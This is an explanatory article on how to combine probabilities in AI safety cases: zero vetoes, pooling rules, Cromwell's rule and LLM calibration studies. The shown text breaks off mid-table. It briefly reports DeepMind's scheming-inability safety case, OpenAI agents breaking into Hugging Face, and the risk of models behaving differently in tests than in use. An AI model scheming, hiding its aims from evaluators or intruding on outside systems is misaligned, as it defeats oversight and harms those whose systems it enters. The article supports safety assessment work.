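# Near-zero probabilities and conjoined subclaims in AI safety cases

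## What is an AI safety case, and what does a probability attached to it mean?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long written safety cases. AI companies and government AI safety institutes have begun to adapt the practice to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) as a basis for deciding whether to train or release a system.

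Someone who has to act on a safety case will want to know how confident to be in it. A natural way to express that confidence is as a probability. One way to get this probability is to estimate one for each part of the argument and combine them, usually by multiplying. A single estimate of zero then makes the whole product zero, however strong the rest of the evidence is, and a few dozen small doubts can leave very little confidence in the conclusion. Whether such a result reflects the system or only the method depends on what the parts of the argument are and what their probabilities mean.

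### The parts of a safety case

Many AI safety cases follow a scheme called Claims–Arguments–Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about some object, evidence as an artefact (such as a test result) that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that links the evidence to the claim.

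An invented example shows how these fit together. A company wants to give its staff an AI assistant that can read the customer database. The top claim of its safety case is that the assistant will not pass customer records to anyone outside the company. Three subclaims support it:

- A filter strips customer records from every email the assistant drafts.
- A reviewer removes any customer record from the assistant's code before the code leaves the company.
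- The assistant has no internet connection of its own.

The top claim is the parent claim of these three subclaims. In a full-sized case, each subclaim would have its own subclaims, and so on down to claims that rest directly on evidence or that the author openly assumes.

The filter, the reviewer and the missing connection keep the records in only if emails, code and a direct connection are the only ways out, which the list doesn't state. This condition is a sideclaim, which must hold for the step from subclaims to parent claim to be sound. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the standard engineering version, a case divided up by hazards. There the sideclaim is that the analysts have found all the hazards and have considered them both individually and in combination.

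Evidence usually enters a safety case in two steps, a measurement and an inference from it to the claim the case needs. Suppose the company's engineers planted 5,000 fake customer records in draft emails and the filter removed every one. Someone must still justify inferring from that result that the filter catches real records in every email. This inference is a good place to look for a defeater, which is a specific doubt that, if upheld, undermines part of the argument. For instance, the planted records might all have been in English, when the assistant also writes to customers in German.

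### Why a step is normally a conjunction

A conjunction is a claim that is true only if all its parts are true. The company's argument has this form, because a good filter and a careful reviewer don't help if the assistant can post records straight to a website.

Bloomfield and Rushby make the form a requirement. Their method, Assurance 2.0, is a stricter way of building and assessing safety cases, and in it every step should be deductive: if the sideclaim and all the subclaims are true, the parent claim has to be true as well. Where the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the parent, they argue, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing. Writing C for the parent claim, W for the sideclaim and S₁ to S₃ for the subclaims, the step reads:

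(W and S₁ and S₂ and S₃) implies C.

The sideclaim serves a different purpose from the subclaims, but logically it is one more claim in the list, and it has a probability like the others.

The implication holds in only one direction. If the assistant does have an internet connection, the company's argument fails, but the assistant might still never leak a record. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore mark a parent claim with a false subclaim as "unsupported" rather than false. For the same reason, the chance that W, S₁, S₂ and S₃ are all true is only a lower limit on the chance that C is true, although Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two as approximately equal. That seems fair when the argument lists everything that prevents a leak, but it is pessimistic when the argument omits some of the system's protections.

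### The vocabulary of probability

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes a claim, given what they know. An assessor who assigns 0.9 to the claim about the filter has a confidence of 0.9 in it and a doubt of 0.1. This figure is not a frequency measured across many such filters, and another careful assessor might choose a different one.

A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A assuming B is true. Suppose the assessor also has a confidence of 0.9 that the code reviewer works, but would lower it to 0.7 on learning that the email filter does not work, because the same hurried team set up both. The 0.7 is P(reviewer works | filter does not work). Two claims are independent if learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. If the filter and the reviewer were independent, the probability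 that both work would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With the shared team it is slightly higher, 0.83, because the failures tend to occur together.

Odds restate a probability p as p/(1 − p), so 0.9 becomes 9, or nine to one. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here 0.95 in base 10. The point of the conversion is that it makes the effect of evidence easy to calculate. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If the test with planted records would come out clean with probability 0.9 given a working filter, and with probability 0.09 given a faulty one, the ratio is 10. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

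new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 9 × 10 = 90,

which is a probability of about 0.989. On the log-odds scale the clean test simply adds 1, taking 0.95 to 1.95. Another test would add its own amount, provided the two results are independent of each other both when the filter works and when it does not.

I. J. Good used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to measure the weight of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures of this type because a high final probability can mislead. The assessor in the example ends at 0.989, but she was already at 0.9 before the test, and a reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell how much the test raised it. For assessors who are uneasy with decimals, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest words with representative values, such as 0.99 for "very confident", 0.5 for "neutral" and 0.01 for "very surprised" if the claim were true.

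### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

Some claims include a probability. Instead of claiming that the filter strips customer records from every email, the company could claim that it misses fewer than 1 record in 10,000. The miss rate is a property of the filter. If the assessor is 0.95 confident that the claim is true, that number describes her knowledge. The remaining 0.05 covers both a filter that misses 1 record in 9,000 and one that misses 1 in 3.

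Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecaster who says it will be sunny all day tomorrow. If such forecasts have been wrong 1 time in 20, and the record is a guide to the future, then 95% is the right confidence in the forecast. The example clarifies the concept, but confidence in a safety case is harder to estimate because frontier AI has no comparable record of safety cases that proved right or wrong.

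A developer can state a higher probability of harm in a claim to gain more confidence that the claim is true. "The system poses no cyber risk" is a very strong claim, and few assessors will have much confidence in an argument for it. "The probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage is at most Z%" is weaker and easier to believe. Bloomfield and Rushby advise anyone who needs an explicit reliability figure to put it in the claim and argue for it with evidence and a suitable theory of reliability. They treat confidence computed from outside the argument mainly as a tool for comparing arguments.

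Manufacturers in other industries can also justify a probabilistic claim indirectly, by showing that they followed a standard that ties the amount of assurance work to the level of risk. Examples include ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI has no such standard and that developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

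If confidence is the subjective probability that a claim is true, a confidence of zero means the assessor is certain the claim is false. Barrett and colleagues instead describe zero confidence as no probability that the argument adequately supports the claim, which is a much weaker statement. An assessor with no test results has no support for the claim that the filter works, but also no grounds for being sure that it fails. If she records that lack of support as 0 and then multiplies, she treats missing evidence as certainty of failure.

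### Soundness, then defeaters, then numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby examine a case's logic, its probabilities, the doubts raised against it and the risks left over. They calculate probabilities only after assessors have judged the argument sound, and they don't count an argument as sound while it has an unresolved defeater.

The first step is to check that the argument is valid, meaning that its logic holds whatever its claims mean. In Assurance 2.0, software can do this by checking that the argument has one top claim, no disconnected pieces, and evidence or stated assumptions at the bottom of every branch. To be sound, the argument also needs good reasoning steps and good evidence, which only people can judge. The assessors' confidence must be "indefeasible", meaning that they have looked for doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

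Developers and outside critics should then look for defeaters. To resolve the doubt about German emails, the company's engineers could repeat their test with German records. If the filter catches every record, the defeater is refuted. If some get through, the defeater stands, and the company has to change the filter or the argument. The company may also leave a doubt in the case as residual, but it then has to show that the chance of being wrong about it, combined with the worst consequence, stays below some threshold of concern.

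The assessor assigns probabilities only after this, estimating one for each bottom-level claim given its evidence and one for each assumption. The assessor then works upwards, either multiplying confidences or, more cautiously, adding doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the absolute values carry little significance. They use the figures to see which parts of an argument are weak and whether a cheaper body of evidence would lower confidence much. Their later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), presents a new method of calculation but keeps logic and the testing of doubts as the primary criteria.

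Bloomfield and Rushby hold the numbers back because Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that all of them could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspected that those methods were using probability to check soundness, for which it is poorly suited, as well as to measure confidence. In 2024 they had not yet tested this conjecture on Graydon and Holloway's examples, but in their 2025 report they state that their new method withstands those examples.

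The order matters for very low estimates. An assessor who thinks a subclaim is almost certainly false has, in effect, found a defeater. Under these rules, she should send the argument back for repair rather than multiply her near-zero figure with the other probabilities. If she skips the first two stages, nothing prevents her from including that figure in the multiplication.

### Safety cases in frontier AI, 2025 and 2026

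A safety case is harder to make for an AI system than for a reactor or a railway signal. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a model can do after training it, often test it without an agreed right answer to compare against, and may update it while other companies' products depend on it. As a result, the practice of writing safety cases for AI is still new.

One of the most explicit public examples is Google DeepMind's 2025 case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. According to the case, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation to do such harm, and tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's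 Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clarity, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy the model or meant it as exploratory research. They also found a reason to doubt the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth.

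Published cases with a probability on every subclaim are hard to find. Two of DeepMind's reviewers tried weighing its test results with measures like Good's. They valued the discipline but reported that the outputs "were not directly useful". Barrett, Fox and colleagues put numbers on a seven-component fragment of a published template for arguing that a model cannot help cyberattackers. This was a research exercise, and no release decision depended on it. They found the components difficult to quantify but thought the effort of producing estimates could improve a case.

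OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works by reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover training but not deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had already introduced, alongside a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Both documents describe policy, and neither is a safety case for a particular model that an outsider could check. Anthropic has produced risk reports, which the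 evaluation organisation METR has reviewed.

A company that builds on somebody else's model has less evidence to use in its safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues observe that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could include in the case for their own product, but that frontier developers do not currently make these available. They also worry that documents drafted with AI can look coherent when nobody involved understands the argument. The company with the customer database would have to rely on its own tests and whatever the developer published to estimate how its assistant behaves, and any probability it attached to a subclaim would be only as reliable as that evidence.

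## Why can one zero cancel all the other evidence?

Bayes' theorem combines pieces of evidence by multiplying, and a product with a zero in it is zero. A rule has a zero veto if a single input of zero makes its result zero. Only some rules for combining the opinions of several assessors have a zero veto, so the choice of rule can decide whether one sceptic's zero overrides everyone else's opinion.

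### A zero in the prior and a zero in the likelihood

Write F for the claim that the company's email filter works and E for an observation, such as the clean test with planted records. Bayes' theorem is then

P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / P(E).

P(F) is the prior, the assessor's probability before she learns of E. P(E | F) is the likelihood, the probability of observing E if the filter works. If either one is zero, P(F | E) is zero. (If P(E) is zero as well, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer.)

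Suppose an assessor distrusts the team that built the filter so much that he gives F a prior of 0. The clean test had a likelihood ratio of 10, which raised his colleague's odds from 9 to 90. The assessor's odds stay at 0 × 10 = 0, and a thousand more clean tests would not change them.

A likelihood of zero cancels all the evidence that the assessor has already counted. Suppose the colleague, whose odds are 90, hears from an engineer that a log entry shows a customer record in an outgoing email. She reasons that a working filter would never have let the record out, so she sets P(report | F) to 0 and multiplies 90 by 0. The result would still be zero if her odds had been 90 million. Her new probability of zero then becomes the prior for whatever she learns next, so it stays at zero even if the engineer admits the following day that he misread the log. She mistakenly treated the report of a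 leak as if it were the leak. Engineers do misread logs, so P(report | F) was small but not zero.

On the log-odds scale, a probability of zero is minus infinity, and adding any finite amount of evidence leaves it there. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that an assessor who starts from a finite prior would need infinitely strong evidence to reach zero. Certainty that the filter works corresponds to log odds of plus infinity. If one item of evidence contributes minus infinity and another contributes plus infinity, the sum is undefined.

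By contrast, missing evidence adds 0 on this scale, because an observation that is equally likely whether or not the filter works has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

The simplest example is a naive Bayes classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes by multiplying one likelihood per word, as if words occurred independently within each class. Suppose the company's filter is a classifier of this kind, trained on 200 emails that contain customer records and a larger number that don't. The word "Rechnung", German for invoice, occurs in none of the 200, so the program estimates its probability in such emails as 0/200. A new email arrives with a customer's name, home address and account number, and the word "Rechnung". The product for the class "contains a record" is zero, so the filter lets the email out. Programmers call this the zero-frequency problem and usually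 avoid it by adding a small amount to every count.

The zero in that example means only that 200 emails were too few. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* considers a similar problem in medicine, where a new contrast agent has been given to 167 patients, none of whom had a particular serious reaction. The maximum likelihood estimate, the probability that best fits those data, is zero. Yet a common rule of thumb, three divided by the number of patients, gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8%. An analyst who multiplied other probabilities by this zero would be treating 167 uneventful cases as proof that the reaction can't happen.

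### Ten good results and one very bad one

A value close to zero doesn't have an absolute veto, but it can outweigh a great deal. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds and has ten independent items of evidence, each three times as probable if the filter works as if it doesn't. Their combined likelihood ratio is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which takes her from 50% to 99.998%. Then an eleventh item comes in with a ratio of 0.000001:

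1 × 59,049 × 0.000001 = 0.059049.

Those odds correspond to a probability of 0.059049/1.059049, or about 5.6%. In base-10 log-odds, each of the ten items adds 0.477, for a total of 4.77, and the eleventh subtracts 6, which leaves −1.23. Three more items with a ratio of 3 would raise her probability to 61%, but no number of them could raise a probability of exactly zero.

The result is very sensitive to the size of the eleventh ratio:

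| Likelihood ratio of the eleventh item | Final probability that the filter works |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.3% |
| 0.0001 | 85.5% |
| 0.00001 | 37.1% |
| 0.000001 | 5.6% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 0% |

If all eleven ratios are right, 5.6% is correct and the ten good results should count for that little. But a ratio of 0.000001 is an extreme judgement. If a faulty filter would produce the eleventh observation half the time, this ratio implies that a working filter would produce it once in two million tries. A ratio of 0.001 would give 98.3% instead of 5.6%, so an assessor who would have been as happy to write 0.001 has no basis for choosing between the two answers.

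### Pooling the opinions of several assessors

So far one person has been combining evidence, but a company might instead ask five people for their probability that the filter works and pool the answers. Suppose four of them give 0.9 and the fifth gives something much lower. The table shows four ways to pool their answers, where p is a probability, o is the corresponding odds and n is the number of assessors. Each method gives the assessors equal weight.

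| Rule | Formula | Fifth gives 0.01 | Fifth gives 0.000001 | Fifth gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 37% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then o/(1 + o) | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Product of odds | o₁ × … × oₙ, then o/(1 + o) | 98.5% | 0.7% | 0% |

A single zero can't cancel the other estimates in an arithmetic mean, because one assessor in five can never lower the mean by more than 0.2. But the mean also barely changes when the fifth assessor's estimate drops from 0.01 to 0.000001, even if that assessor has good grounds for the smaller number. The other three rules multiply, so a single zero makes the result zero in all of them.

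Another defect of the plain geometric mean is that its probabilities for a claim and its negation may not add up to 100%. When the fifth assessor gives 0.01, it puts the claim at 37% and the negation at 16%. Scaling both up to total 100% puts the claim at 70%, the same as the geometric mean of odds. The two rules always agree after this correction when there are only a claim and its negation to consider. Statisticians call the corrected rule geometric or logarithmic pooling.

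Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review the reasons for choosing one pooling rule over another. The case for the arithmetic mean requires that the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and that the group agree with its members whenever they all agree on everything. When there are more than two possible states of the world, only weighted arithmetic means meet both requirements. They are also easy to apply, and they prevent anyone from shifting the group's view of one event by adding another to the agenda. Dietrich and List think this justifies the arithmetic mean as a fair procedure, but not as a way of making the best use of the members' information.

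The usual argument for geometric pooling is that it is consistent with Bayesian updating. Suppose two assessors assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, which are odds of 9 and 1, and then both learn the result of the clean test, which has a likelihood ratio of 10. If they pool first, the geometric mean of their odds is 3, and the test raises it to 30. If they update first, their odds become 90 and 10, and the geometric mean is again 30. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, pooling first gives 95.9% and updating first gives 94.9%. Statisticians call a rule "externally Bayesian" if the order never matters. Dietrich and List argue that this property is important because, without it, a person who holds a piece of information can influence the outcome by choosing when to release it.

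Geometric pooling passes this test because its weights add up to 1. If every assessor multiplies by the same likelihood L, the pool is multiplied by L^w₁ × … × L^wₙ, which equals L. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions no other formula passes. Without such conditions, other formulas also pass, and Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, identified all of them. Dietrich and List find the extra conditions technical and not compelling in themselves, so the argument favours geometric pooling but does not quite single it out.

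The consistency argument also assumes that the assessors share their information. If five people have each run a different test and each arrived at 0.9, the group has more evidence than any one member, so its probability should be above 0.9. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying in such cases. The product of odds in the table is the version for people who started with no shared information. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derived a similar product formula for experts whose judgements are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. They also derived the arithmetic mean from Bayes' theorem, for a decision-maker who specifies only the average of what she expects the experts to say and imposes a consistency condition.

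Assessors of a safety case have mostly read the same documents, which favours geometric pooling over the product. But according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, the arithmetic mean is the most frequently used rule in fields from meteorology to medical diagnosis, and it often does better than more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data. Forecasters who prefer the geometric mean of odds sometimes push the result further from 50%. *Aggregating forecasts* describes a version that scales up the result by a factor fitted to the data, but a zero remains zero after scaling.

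Dietrich and List exclude zeros by applying their geometric and multiplicative rules only to assessors who give every possible state of the world a positive probability. Otherwise, one assessor could rule out the claim and another could rule out its negation. The pool would then give both a probability of zero, which is incoherent.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, devised an example in which two zeros rule out every possibility except one that both experts thought very unlikely. He used it to criticize Dempster's rule, part of a theory of evidence developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. In that theory, an expert distributes a total belief of 1 over the possible answers, or over sets of answers if the expert can't choose between them. To combine two experts' beliefs, the rule multiplies each belief of one by each belief of the other, discards the products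 of contradictory beliefs, and scales up the rest to sum to 1.

In the version that R Project's *Zadeh Example* restates, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The products are:

- meningitis and concussion, 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, a contradiction
- meningitis and tumour, 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, a contradiction
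- tumour and concussion, 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, a contradiction
- tumour and tumour, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

The rule discards 0.9999 of the total and scales the remaining 0.0001 up to 1, so a tumour that both doctors thought very unlikely becomes certain. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the result is 1 for any positive values, even if each doctor gives the tumour a chance of one in a billion.

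The tumour becomes certain because the first doctor gives concussion a probability of 0 and the second gives meningitis a probability of 0, although neither number appears in the list. Geometric pooling and the product rule would also make the tumour certain if zeros were allowed as inputs. If each doctor instead moves 0.001 from the favoured diagnosis to the excluded one, the probability of a tumour under Dempster's rule falls from 100% to 4.8%. The arithmetic mean of the original probabilities would have given 1%.

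Specialists still disagree about what the example proves. Shafer replied to Zadeh in 1984, and Nic Wilson, in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, found the reply convincing. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) attributes the odd result to using the rule where its assumptions don't hold, and describes repairs such as discounting unreliable experts before combining their evidence. R Project models the problem as a small network and gets a realistic answer from Dempster's rule itself. But *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to the common advice to check first how much the experts conflict, because no theory fixes in advance how much conflict is too much. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) gives another example, with two equally reliable doctors, in which the second doctor's diagnosis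 has no influence on the result even when the conflict is low.

The defenders have a point about Zadeh's own example. If both doctors are infallible, the patient has neither concussion nor meningitis, and a tumour is the only diagnosis left. The conclusion seems absurd because nobody believes either doctor meant zero literally.

### Cromwell's rule

The standard rules of probability allow a prior of zero, but the British statistician Dennis Lindley thought that people should not be allowed to use one. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), he called it "unreasonably rigid to fly in the face of all evidence". He proposed an additional requirement that, when a quantity has finitely many possible values, each should have a probability above zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong.

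The positive probability can be tiny. Lindley allows a probability of one in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, so that astronauts returning with samples of it can still change one's mind. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes this later passage. One in a million is −6 in log-odds, and thirteen items of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, are enough to overcome it.

Lindley also showed that a model can contain an unstated zero. Suppose a scientist is certain that a sequence of ones and zeros comes from a process like the tossing of a fair coin. Her certainty implicitly gives every other kind of process probability zero, so after 100 zeros in a row she still puts the chance that the next digit is a one at ½. Lindley had no objection to using such a simple model, provided that the scientist gives it a probability near 1 instead of exactly 1 and is ready to drop it when the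 data look wrong. Similarly, if an AI safety case takes for granted that an AI model behaves in tests as it does in use, no test result can count against that assumption.

Another argument for the rule is that it leaves room for experiments to settle disagreements. Lindley thought that two scientists with different opinions should look for an experiment whose outcome they predict differently. If one of them is certain that the other is wrong, no such experiment can settle their disagreement.

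Some Bayesians say that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, much as infinity is not an integer. Moving from a probability of 0.99999 to 1 adds only 0.00001, but it raises the odds from 99,999:1 to infinity. The log-odds line extends indefinitely in both directions (Arbital's *Bayes' rule*), and probabilities of 0 and 1 have no position on it.

The objection to ruling out probabilities of 0 and 1 is that logic needs both. "The filter works or it doesn't" has probability 1, and "the filter works and it doesn't" has probability 0. Textbook definitions of probability rely on these values, and without them an assessor could not require her probabilities for a complete list of possibilities to add up to 1. Lindley therefore exempted logic from his rule, and Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* states the exemption in the same terms. A person can still reasonably give a probability of 0.1 to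 the millionth digit of π being 7 before anyone does the calculation, but afterwards the probability is 0 or 1. Crocker's *For Bayes* rejects the exemption, arguing that people who are not omniscient can't be certain even of simple mathematics.

These positions are compatible. A contradiction has probability zero, but an assessor who believes she has found one may be mistaken. The dispute has little effect on most of a safety case, because claims about filters, reviewers and network connections are empirical, and Cromwell's rule applies to them without exception. Assessors can enforce this rule by setting a floor, the smallest value that an estimate may take.

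### A dissenting assessor and a refuted claim

A zero should sometimes decide the result. The numbers 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have a product of 0 and an arithmetic mean of 0.6. Which answer is more sensible depends on what the numbers represent.

Suppose the three numbers are assessors' probabilities that the email filter works. All three assessors are judging the same claim, any of them may be mistaken, and two have found good reason to trust the filter. Reporting 0 would treat one assessor's opinion as infallible and ignore the other two. 0.6 is crude, but it reflects all three opinions.

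Now suppose one assessor has given the three numbers to the three subclaims in the company's argument: 0.9 to the filter, 0.9 to the code reviewer, and 0 to the claim that the assistant has no internet connection of its own, because an engineer has shown her the connection working. The argument needs all three subclaims, and a good filter is no evidence that the connection is missing. The sensible probability for the whole argument is 0, and the average of 0.6 would be absurd, because a conjunction can't be more probable than its least probable part. Strictly, she should follow Cromwell's rule and use a number slightly above 0 in case the demonstration was faulty, but that makes no practical difference to the argument.

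The dissenting assessor may be right, but without evidence her zero is one opinion among three. The company claims that the filter strips records from every email, so a single real miss would refute the claim. If she has an email that the filter missed, she should show it to the other two assessors, who can check that the record is genuine and that the filter was running. Once they confirm both, their probabilities will drop close to zero, and so will the pooled figure under any of the rules, including the arithmetic mean.

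The assessors should therefore have this discussion about each subclaim before anyone multiplies the probabilities together. If a probability is still near zero afterwards, it is a defeater, and the argument goes back for repair.

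## Where do near-zero estimates come from, and how far can they be trusted?

An assessor who writes 0 beside a subclaim may mean that the claim is logically impossible, that a test never produced the event in question, that her estimate was too small to write down, or that she feels sure the claim is false. In each case, multiplying by the 0 makes the whole product zero, but only a logical impossibility justifies that result.

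Much of the recent evidence on extreme estimates comes from language models, because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions cheaply. The results matter for safety cases because Barrett and colleagues have proposed using language models to estimate the probabilities in them.

### Impossible claims

If the assistant does have an internet connection, the company's three subclaims can't all be true, so an assessor can multiply by zero. That zero applies only to the claim as worded. If the assistant can reach the internet through the company's mail server, someone has to decide whether that counts as a connection "of its own". Contradictions can also be hard to find. David Kinney points out that a person's beliefs either allow a claim a positive probability or rule it out, but there may be no computer that can work out which in a reasonable time. An assessor who strongly suspects a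 contradiction but can't show it should assign a small probability instead of zero.

### Tests in which nothing happened

The filter caught all 5,000 planted records, but this gives the engineers only an upper limit on its miss rate, and only for inputs like those in the test. If the filter misses 1 record in 10,000, a test of this size would still find no misses 61% of the time. At that rate, a company whose assistant put 100,000 records a day into draft emails would leak about ten of them daily. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that even very rare failures can become certain to happen eventually when a model is used at large scale.

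Researchers can sometimes replace such a zero with a positive estimate. The method in *Estimating Rare Events* splits one rare event into a chain of less rare ones. It scores samples of a model's internal activity by how close they come to the failure, discards those below a threshold, resamples from the rest, and repeats with a higher threshold. If 1 in 10 samples passes at each of six thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, without a million tests. A company that only rents access to someone else's model usually can't see that internal activity, so it can report only the upper limit.

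### Small numbers rounded down

If a form accepts only whole percentages, an assessor who thinks a claim has a 0.3% chance of being true will write 0. That 0 could stand for any probability below 0.5%, such as one in 250 or one in a billion, and the previous section's example with eleven items of evidence showed how much such differences can matter. The remedy is to ask again on a finer scale, for instance "one chance in how many?"

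What a 0 means also depends on the wording of the question. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) told language models that 0 means "definitely will NOT happen" and asked for a single integer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defined 0 as "almost no chance" of being correct, so a 0 given in response to that prompt doesn't mean that being correct is impossible.

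Language models also favour a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Three values accounted for 78% to 92% of each model's responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. They also tried other scales, and one from 0 to 20 was better than the standard scale at separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones. But the smallest positive value on that scale is 5%, which is too coarse for a safety case that needs to state a risk of one in a thousand.

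A language model produces a number by selecting from possible digits, each with its own probability, and the usual practice records only the selected digit. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) recovers some of the lost detail by averaging the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. If a model had a 70% chance of writing 0 and a 30% chance of writing 5, for example, the average would be 1.5. This average reflects how likely the model was to write each number, and it still needs to be checked against the facts.

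### Zeros from overconfidence

In Dai and Wang's study, answers given with the highest confidence were often wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions, and 79% of those answers were correct. Anyone who used that confidence in a calculation would have entered a 0% chance of error when the actual rate was 21%. GPT-5.2's most common confidence was 95, and 85% of those answers were correct.

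An overconfident zero is useful to a reader only if the assessor has a track record from which to estimate a replacement. If the assessor's zeros on similar questions have proved wrong 21 times in 100, 0.21 is a better estimate than 0.

Overconfidence in a safety case can come from the doubts as well as the confidences, so reviewers need to question both. An unjustified doubt of 0 is harder to notice than an unjustified confidence of 0, because it makes the total look only a little better than it should, while a confidence of 0 reduces the total to zero.

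Results on forecasting questions are more mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five frontier models on questions from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. All five were overconfident. Their average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency ranged from 12 to 40 percentage points, and extended reasoning made it worse. Only one model did better than a forecaster who assigns every question a probability equal to the overall share of questions that resolve "yes".

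Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found more cautious forecasts. They gave four Claude models and two smaller Qwen models 3,000 resolved market questions, with no other information. On events after the training period, the Claude models gave similar, hedged forecasts. Their Brier scores (the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded 0 or 1) were between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.216. Pulling every model's forecasts towards 50% would improve an overconfident model's forecasts but worsen those of a model that already hedges.

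We can't learn much about very small probabilities from either result, and Brier scores are a poor way to study them. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.000001. If the event happens, their scores are 0.98 and 1.00, although the second forecaster's error was far more serious. If it doesn't happen, the scores differ by 0.0001. *Estimating Rare Events* proposes a new family of scoring rules because the probabilities it deals with span many orders of magnitude.

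### Do a model's probabilities agree with each other?

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether language models' probabilities obey the law of total probability. If z stands for the possible states of some unknown fact, the law says

P(X) = sum over z of P(z) × P(X | z).

In one of his problems, X is the claim that a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three sources have reported on it, and the unknown fact is whether one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is a careful source or a careless one. The records imply a probability of 0.258 that the Gazette is careful. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if it is and 0.374 if it isn't, so

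P(X) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. His measure of incoherence, the residual, is the difference in log-odds between the model's direct answer for P(X) and the figure computed from its other answers. He uses natural logarithms, so a residual of 0.1 near 50% is a difference of about 2.5 percentage points.

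Other problems involved fault-diagnosis logs, tables of counts, and invented claims that are true only if all of several sub-claims are true. Some problems stated every probability, while others used words such as "usually". Seven models each answered the same 1,590 prompts, and the main results cover 90 problems.

Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so Potash had to clip extreme answers before computing residuals. He normally clipped them to 0.01 and 0.99, and checked the results using 0.001 and 0.999 instead.

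| Model | Answers of exactly 0 or 1 | Mean residual, limits 0.01 and 0.99 | Mean residual, limits 0.001 and 0.999 | Mean error against the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.7% | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.34 |
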